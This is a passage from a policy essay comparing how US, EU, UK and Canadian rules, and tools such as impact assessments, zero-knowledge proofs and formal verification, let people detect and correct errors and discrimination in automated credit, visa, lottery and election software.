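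CK doesn't need evidence of a fault, whereas Jennings could not get the voting machines' code in Sarasota without it. The authority or court sees the trade secret first and can compare it with the explanation. It will need people who can make that comparison, and according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the rule is likely to add to the workload of data protection authorities.

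### Can the applicant find a mistake?

American notices work best when the mistake is in a credit report. If a lender writes "delinquent past or present credit obligations" to someone who has always paid on time, she knows at once that something is wrong. The letter must name the agency that supplied the report. She has 60 days to request a free copy, and she can dispute the entry without hiring a lawyer or understanding the model.

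Mistakes elsewhere can be harder to find, and whether an applicant finds them can depend on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose the lender mistyped the income of the applicant with 90 points, and the correct figure is worth 58 points instead of 30. With the correct figure she would have had 118 points and got the loan. If the lender compares her with borderline applicants, it lists income as the first reason for refusal, so she will check it. If it compares her with all applicants, her income scores only two points below average. A lender whose model has fifty inputs will then probably not mention income, and she will never learn about the mistake.

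Europeans can ask for a copy of all the personal data a company has processed about them, and that copy would include the wrong income whatever the company thought its main reason was. But they have to ask, and a company that resists can make the answer nearly worthless. OQ complained in October 2018 and got her ruling from the CJEU five years later. CK waited more than five years after a court first agreed with her. An American letter contains less but arrives within 30 days, and most people who want a loan can't wait years for it.

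There is little evidence of how often either kind of reason helps anyone. Of the refused Apple Card applicants who joined the programme on how to qualify, about 7 percent had got a card by the time of the New York regulator's report. Some of them might have qualified without the advice, and other participants may have got a card later, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the advice.

### Can she challenge the rule?

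An applicant may accept the facts but object to how the lender used them. For example, she may think that the age of her car has nothing to do with whether she repays a loan. She can learn from an American notice that it counted, but no general rule requires the lender to justify using it. She can try a lender with a different model, which fits the Senate committee's expectation that the notices would improve competition among lenders. But competition helps less if most lenders buy scores from the same few agencies.

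European law goes further. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, the person can contest it, give her own view and have a human review the case. German law also requires a recognised statistical method to show that the data in a score are relevant to what the score predicts. If SCHUFA used the age of people's cars in its scores, an applicant could ask a court whether it had evidence that this was relevant.

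The right to a human review may help applicants less than it seems to. The bank employee who reviews a refusal may have the same score the software used and know no more than the applicant about how the agency calculated it. The employee can correct an obvious error or consider a new payslip, just as the loan officers in China used information the software lacked. But few banks could expect their staff to judge whether the agency's rule is sound.

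### Can she detect discrimination?

A single letter can give the true reason for a refusal and still reveal very little about discrimination. In the earlier example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the lender refused applicants with short credit histories at the same rate for both sexes, which meant refusing 350 men and 560 women. All 910 could receive the same letter giving the same correct reason, and no woman could tell from hers that the rule had led the lender to refuse more women than men.

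Anyone who had all the letters and knew each applicant's sex could see the pattern, but even card issuers generally don't know applicants' sex.

Occasionally a specific reason points to possible discrimination. If the student lender Earnest had told an applicant that other students at her college often failed to repay, she might have wondered which colleges had such records, and a lawyer certainly would have. "Insufficient projected income" would not have prompted that question. This is the best argument for the specific wording that the withdrawn 2023 circular called for, and it is stronger now that federal credit law covers only intentional discrimination.

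The notices may also deter less than Congress hoped. A prejudiced credit manager in 1976 had to write down a reason he could defend, and some managers may have changed their minds while looking for one. A model produces its reasons automatically after each refusal, so nobody at the lender faces the same pressure to reconsider unless they read the letters.

The CJEU's suggestion about different data could give an applicant a better way to test for discrimination. The expert in Vienna named sex as an example of data that might have gone into CK's score. If it did, she could ask whether the agency would have scored a man with otherwise identical data higher. A truthful "yes" would be strong evidence of disparate treatment, but a truthful "no" would be much weaker evidence against discrimination, since the model might still rely on a proxy for sex.

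## New oversight rules and tools, tested on the cases

Refused applicants can ask for reasons, request their data or sue, but only after the decision. Some governments now also impose duties that apply before an office uses the software, and computer scientists have built tools that could let outsiders check it. The best way to test these duties and tools is to see which of the known failures each would have caught.

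### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's federal government has had such duties since April 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system, and publish the result. The answers are scored for risk, and the total score places the system on one of four levels. The table lists the main duties as they stood before an amendment in June 2025.

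| Level | Expected effect on people | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None | Software may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

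The department also earns points for precautions, such as consulting experts or planning how people can appeal. Suppose a system collects 54 percent of the possible risk points, which puts it at level III. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points for precautions, the risk score drops by 15 percent and the system falls to level II, where software may decide alone. Since the department fills in the questionnaire itself, it has a reason to rate its precautions generously.

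Some duties apply at every level. The department must test for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it, such as for a court case. An assistant deputy minister is responsible for all of this unless the department names someone else.

Duties like these might well have prevented the failure of the 2012 US visa lottery. The managers would have had to revisit the assessment when they replaced a working program, and they would have known which official was responsible for the draw. An outside reviewer could have spotted the feedback loop in the British visa tool without seeing any code, because the Home Office's criteria counted past refusals as evidence against a nationality.

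All of this depends on departments following the directive, and little public evidence shows how many do. In autumn 2024, five years after the directive took effect, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that a senior official confirm compliance in a signed report. It also proposed a yearly public summary, and records of complaints and of cases where staff overruled the software. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

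Records of overrides would be especially useful because they show whether staff ever disagree with the software, and for which applicants. British managers had this information about the visa tool, but they used it to check officers who had overridden its grade.

### What the EU AI Act will require, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on systems for uses it lists as "high-risk", including scoring people's credit and assessing visa applicants. The company that supplies such a system must test it against measures chosen in advance, check its training data for bias and make it log events automatically. The lender or visa office that uses it must assign trained people with the authority to overrule it and keep the logs for at least six months.

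These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date, because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies that check compliance. The dates are now as follows:

- Since 2 August 2026, the parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone have applied. They are mainly duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
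- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to new systems for credit scoring and visas.
- By 2 August 2030, public authorities' older systems must comply.
- By the end of 2030, AI in the Visa Information System and other large EU databases must comply if it was in service before August 2027.

A private lender's older system has no deadline for compliance. The Act will cover a credit model that is in use before December 2027 only if the lender later changes its design significantly. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch models before that date and avoid significant design changes afterwards, even those that would make the models fairer.

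The postponement also affects the right to an explanation under Article 86, which lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. The EU did not postpone this article, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who invokes Article 86 today may find that it does not yet cover any system.

SCHUFA and the Home Office both argued that their software did not make the decision. That argument will not exempt a system from the duties once they apply. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a credit agency's score is high-risk even if another company makes the decision, and a supplier can't avoid the duties by adding a human reviewer. One of the examples in the guidelines is a system that uses nationality to rank visa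 applicants by their risk of overstaying, so that some groups get more intensive checks. This is very close to what the British tool did. The final version of the guidelines is expected by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

The draft also favours lenders in places by excluding premium credit cards, loans for travel and software that only sets a price. A supplier would have to show that its system is used only for such products, which would be hard for a card as widely held as Apple's.

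The value of testing depends on the measure the supplier chooses. A supplier that tests a visa tool by how often its grades match officers' past decisions will repeat the Home Office's mistake, and the tool will pass. The log rule is also weak. Keeping logs for six months improves on Canada's Chinook notes, which officers lost at the end of a session, but it is too short for a case like that of OQ, who waited five years for a ruling on her SCHUFA score.

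One change in the 2026 regulation should help to find discrimination. Companies may now use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary and under safeguards, to detect and correct bias in any AI system. Previously, only suppliers of high-risk systems could do this.

Some visa offices are already using automated tools, ahead of 2027. *New policy brief on migration* (Schmid, 2026) reports that the Netherlands uses algorithms to cross-check records and build profiles of applications. The brief, by researchers in Brussels and Maastricht, proposes a common EU system for testing such tools and would leave every final decision to an officer. Given how the grades in Croydon worked, common tests would be more useful than an officer's sign-off alone.

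### Software that a law about AI can miss

The AI Act applies only to AI, and much of the software that failed in these cases probably does not qualify as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, either from data or from knowledge encoded by experts. It excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and ordinary spreadsheets and databases that sort records by fixed criteria.

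Canada's directive instead covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, however simple. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only summarise a file or present information from several sources to an officer. It excludes plain calculations, the application of clear legal criteria such as a minimum age, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed.

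The table shows how both sets of rules would apply to software from the cases if each program had been in use in the EU or Canada with all the duties in force.

| Software | EU AI Act | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery script | Probably not AI | Probably outside, since it replaces nobody's judgment |
| British visa tool | High-risk use, but perhaps not AI | Covered, if built after April 2020 |
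| Chinook | Probably not AI | Fits the description, but dates from 2018 |
| Ballot counter | Not high-risk, even if it is AI | Probably outside, as a calculation |
| Learned credit model | High-risk | Outside, if a private lender uses it |

Whether the Act would cover the British tool could depend on how its scores were set. The tool ran in an Access database, and staff chose the factors and updated the scores, apparently by hand. If a learned model had calculated the risk for each group and a simple program had applied it to applicants, the European Commission would treat the two together as a high-risk AI system. With scores set by hand, the same grades might fall outside the Act, even though their effect on applicants would be the same.

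Ballot counting is outside the high-risk list for another reason. The list covers AI meant to influence how people vote, and the Commission regards a machine that reads and adds up ballots as a technical aid. The gap looks strange because a faulty count can change an election more directly than any advertisement. It does little harm where election law requires paper ballots and proper audits, which protect better than a general law on AI, but the Act doesn't help an election board that has neither.

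For lenders, the dispute is about whether the Act should cover logistic regression, a common method of credit scoring. It multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight derived from data on past loans, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that disagreement between departments of the Commission over this question delayed the guidelines on the definition of AI.

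The guidelines that came out of this dispute can be read as either covering or excluding regression used to decide about people. They exclude systems that improve or speed up "linear or logistic regression methods", partly because such systems do only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that this exclusion concerns systems that make calculations more efficient, and that regression used to decide about people is still covered. That seems the better reading, since the weights are learned from data. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

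If the lenders' reading prevails, a lender could avoid the Act by using a simpler model. Applicants might gain, because a points table is much easier to explain, and data protection law would still apply. But a simple model can also discriminate through a proxy, and the Act would no longer require the lender to look for such discrimination.

A better rule would define the duty by the decision and its effect on people, as Canada does, and drop the exception for calculations when an error could affect thousands of people. Otherwise the duty would not cover a program like the lottery script.

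### Rights to a human decision-maker

Britain has loosened its rules on decisions that software makes alone. Its old law, like Article 22 of the GDPR, allowed them only with a contract, consent or legal authority. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most of them, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. But the organisation must tell people about a significant decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person intervene.

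The Act also defines a decision as made by software alone if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This improves on rules that an official can satisfy by approving everything, but the phrase is still vague. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The British visa tool would probably pass this test. Officers at Croydon read the files and granted nearly half of the red applications, so their involvement was meaningful by any ordinary standard. But the grade may have influenced them, and a rule about whether a person took part does not address that problem. An applicant with a red grade would still have had no right under the Act to learn of the grade.

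The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22 as well. Companies may already automate a decision if a contract requires it. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on this exception even if its staff could have made the decision. Applicants would keep the right to have a person intervene afterwards.

The EU's consumer credit directive, which also covers partly automated assessments, gives borrowers more rights. They can ask for an explanation and a review, and put their own case, even if they weren't refused. In the EU, David Heinemeier Hansson's wife could have demanded an explanation of her low Apple Card limit. The directive probably wouldn't help CK, whom an Austrian mobile phone operator turned down, because an ordinary phone contract isn't a loan.

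The directive has applied only since 20 November 2026, so nobody knows yet how well lenders comply or how often a review changes the result. The experiments on human review suggest that review will work better when the reviewer can check a fact, such as a mistyped income, than when the reviewer has to judge a prediction.

Even a good review helps only the people who ask for it. Suppose faulty software wrongly refuses 500 loan applicants. If 3 percent of them ask for a review and the reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, as in the earlier example, four or five people get their loan and about 495 do not.

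### Proofs about a secret credit model

A lender can seal its model with a commitment and use a zero-knowledge proof to show something about it without revealing it, as the redesigned visa lottery does with its program. A proof about a learned model takes much more work, because it has to cover every multiplication the model performs. There are at least three things a lender might want to prove:

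- The sealed model produced this applicant's score from the facts in her file.
- The lender calculated the explanation in her letter honestly.
- The model's results for men and women differ by no more than a stated amount.

The first proof would have let CK check that her score came from the model the Austrian credit agency had sealed, without revealing the formula.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) develops the second kind of proof. It adapts LIME, a program that explains a model's decisions, so that a company can prove it ran LIME properly on the sealed model. This stops a company from inventing an explanation or running LIME on a different model. The proof alone would not protect against a model built to fool LIME, because running LIME properly on such a model still gives a misleading explanation.

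For the third kind, the main obstacle used to be the size of the model. Earlier systems could handle models with hundreds or thousands of parameters, the numbers that a model learns from data. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved a limit on the unfairness of a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saved time by calculating the limit from the parameters and some summary figures about the applicants, instead of running the model on each applicant. A points table for credit has a few dozen parameters, so computing time is no longer a good reason for a lender to refuse to provide such a proof.

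*FairZK* covers logistic regression and neural networks, but many lenders use large collections of decision trees, which need other methods. Its result is also an upper limit, so if a lender proves that the gap is at most 20 points, the true gap may be two points or 19.

A proof that measures the gap on real applicants has a different weakness, which is that it relies on data the lender supplies. In the earlier example, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. If it leaves 250 refused women out of the sealed file, the women's approval rate rises to 420 out of 750, or 56 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.93. The proof would still be mathematically correct even though the ratio was false. Someone else, such as a regulator or a credit bureau, would need to check that the file is complete, just as an election audit needs a complete list of ballots.

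For now, a regulator with access to the model can answer the same questions with ordinary software. Proofs are most useful to people who don't trust the regulator or can't get it to act, and to lenders that don't want to show their models to regulators in some of the countries where they operate.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification can prove that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, while tests can check only a sample of them. The official tests of Sarasota's voting machines missed most of the ways to choose a candidate. A proof could have shown that, for every possible sequence of touches, the machine stored the choices it displayed when the voter confirmed them.

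Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. A separate program checks each step of each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

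The properties were narrow. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A vote counter with such a proof could still give Ana's votes to Ben, because nobody had specified that it must not.

The 2012 lottery shows how much a proof depends on the specification. If the specification required only that the program return every entry exactly once, the faulty program could be proved to meet it, even though it left the entries roughly in order of arrival. The specification also has to require that every order be equally likely when the seed is random. Neither the faulty program nor the subtler shuffle that favours some orders could then be proved correct.

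That specification is two sentences long, and a lawyer can compare it with the statute's "strictly in a random order". Most rules are harder to write down. A specification for a food stamp program has to include every exception to the three-month limit, and its writer can omit one as easily as the programmer could. Colorado's unlawful limits on cancer patients might also have appeared in the specification, and the program would then have been illegal even if it was proved to match its specification.

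The same is true of the British visa tool. "Give a red grade to every applicant whose nationality is on the list" is a clear specification. It would be easy to prove that the software meets it, but that proof would not help a judge decide whether the list was lawful.

A proof also covers only the program itself. It would not have shown that Sarasota's machines ran the verified version, that their screens were well calibrated, or that voters noticed the race. It would not have revealed Lucas County's missing ballots either, since the counting software apparently worked.

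### Correcting one fault for everyone it affected

Appeals and reviews reach only people who complain, and Kroll and colleagues point out that people who check their own cases won't expose departures from the rule that favoured them. For example, a friend of the operator who receives a visa has no reason to ask how the decision was made.

When a single fault affects many people, the office can instead do the following:

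1. It establishes which version of the program had the fault, and on which dates it was in use.
2. It reruns every decision from that period with the corrected program and the original inputs.
3. It lists everyone whose result changes.
4. It writes to all of them, including those who never complained, and offers a remedy.

A rerun would reach all 500 wrongly refused applicants in the example. It requires the office to have kept the inputs and each version of the program, which a duty to keep logs should ensure. The rerun would also reveal people whom the fault had favoured. Unless they cheated, the office will usually do better to let them keep the result, because they may have relied on it.

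Rerunning works less well when an officer made the final decision. The Home Office could recalculate the grades without the suspect list, but it could not work out what an officer would have decided without seeing a red grade. It could, however, have given the refused applications to new officers with the grade hidden. Croydon refused about 3,300 red applications in the two months that inspectors examined. At the official target of 25 a day, one officer would need 132 working days to decide them all again. The department could afford this because it had charged each applicant a fee.

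A new decision may also come too late, for example after the wedding a visitor had applied to attend. But the office can still delete the refusal from its records, which matters if refusals count against later applications from the same person or country.

When places are limited, a remedy for one person means a loss for another person, as happened when the State Department reran the visa lottery in 2011. Notice could have given the first winners little more than an early, plain explanation of the error.

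When a learned model discriminates, rerunning the decisions cannot establish which applicants the lender wronged. In the earlier example, a fairer model approved 49 more women than the first one, but a third model might be equally fair and accurate and approve a different 49. The lender could invite all the refused women to apply again under the fairer model, which is simpler than choosing among them.

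The law supports group remedies only in part. Under the AI Act, a supplier that finds its high-risk system does not comply must correct or withdraw it and inform the companies that use it. The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to write to the people the system has already affected. But since 27 July 2026, EU consumer organisations have been able to bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the Act. These lawsuits could help borrowers once the high-risk duties apply, but not visa applicants, because they are not consumers of the visa office.

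Someone also has to order the rerun, which is the best reason to name a responsible official in advance. After the failed lottery, the managers said they were unsure which office was in charge of it. The official should be the one who approved the system, as in Canada, rather than the last person to handle the case. Otherwise an office can discipline the people who used the tool, as the Detroit police did after a false facial recognition match.

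### Cost, secrecy and paper compliance

Lenders and governments object that such duties are expensive. The EU partly accepted this objection when it postponed the AI Act, and the complaint about missing standards was fair, since companies could not know exactly what to build. But the cheapest measures would have caught several of the worst failures. Testing the lottery program with a few hundred dummy entries would have exposed its fault, and comparing two totals did expose the error in the Lucas County count. Canada's rules reserve outside review and senior approval for the systems with the greatest effects, which keeps costs down for the rest, provided that departments score their systems honestly.

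A visa office has a stronger case for secrecy about the signs of fraud it looks for. The AI Act deals with this by having visa systems registered in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documents from the authority that supervises it. A charity such as JCWI, which brought the British case, would not have this right and would depend on an equality body to use it. A visa office could at least publish the kinds of facts it uses, such as nationality or age, and keep only the weights and fraud indicators secret.

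The hardest objection to answer is that organisations will fill in the forms and change nothing. Under the AI Act, suppliers of credit and visa systems assess their own compliance. They can also declare that a system on the high-risk list does only minor procedural work, unless it profiles people. They must register and document that claim, and show the documentation to the authorities on request.

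Signed reports and published assessments make a false statement riskier, but an official can sincerely sign a report on a system that doesn't work. A duty is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if it requires figures that an outsider with access to the data can reproduce. Rules could require a visa office to hide the grade from officers in a random sample of cases each year and publish the difference in refusals. They could also require a lender to give its regulator the approval rates for each group and the alternative models it rejected.
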